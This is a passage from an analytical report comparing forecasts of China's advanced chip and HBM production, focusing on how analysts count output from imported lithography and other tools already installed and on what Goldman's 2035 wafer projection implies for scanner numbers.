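| Grunewald, 9.4 million dies in 2026 | Removed | Does not apply to dies | Included |
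| US Commerce Department, at most 200,000 in 2025 | Possibly removed | Included | Included |
| TrendForce, nearly 90% in 2026 | Included | Included | Included |
| Bernstein, 104% in 2028 | Not separated | Not separated | Included |
| Chan and colleagues, 86% in 2030 | Included | Not separated | Included |

The main reason to count chips made with imported tools is that machines already installed keep working. Patel and colleagues were forecasting what China would make under the rules in force, which do not remove scanners from fabs. They add that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. They also don't think the ban on advanced stacking machines for HBM matters much, because older machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. This approach is sensible for a forecast one or two years ahead.

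Epoch AI treats foreign lithography mainly as a limit on quality. It assumes that SMIC can't get past a 5nm-class process before the end of the decade because China lacks better scanners. But it expects CXMT to go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, which requires more machines, some of which may still come from abroad. It notes that Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding stacked dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

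Some analysts discuss what would happen if China lost access to tools or servicing, but don't estimate how much output would remain. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that an abrupt end to ASML's deliveries or servicing would degrade production at CXMT and YMTC. According to *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*, Bernstein thinks the Act would effectively cap China's advanced capacity, which suggests that Bernstein expects existing lines to keep running. TrendForce compares the five or so scanners that China planned to build in 2026 with the 95 deep ultraviolet machines it imported in 2025, but doesn't estimate how many chips either group could make.

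The term "localization ratio" can also mislead, because Bernstein uses it for two different measures. In the bank's Lin (2026), it means Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment market, which Lin expects to see a big increase at memory fabs in 2027 as they switch away from American suppliers. The bank's 55% localization ratio for AI chips is a different measure. Neither ratio shows how many chips could be made with Chinese tools alone.

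Leaving tools out of the calculation is harder to justify in longer forecasts, because the machines already installed can account for less of the projected output. According to Caixin's *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects China's domestic supply of wafers at 7nm and below to grow by 46% a year. Growth at that rate from 20,000 wafers a month in 2026 would bring supply to about 600,000 a month in 2035. At the output per scanner that SemiAnalysis assumed for SMIC, this would take around 375 immersion scanners, while China bought about 260 for all kinds of chips between 2021 and 2025. Goldman's forecast therefore depends on many new scanners, and how domestic the wafers would be depends largely on who builds the scanners.
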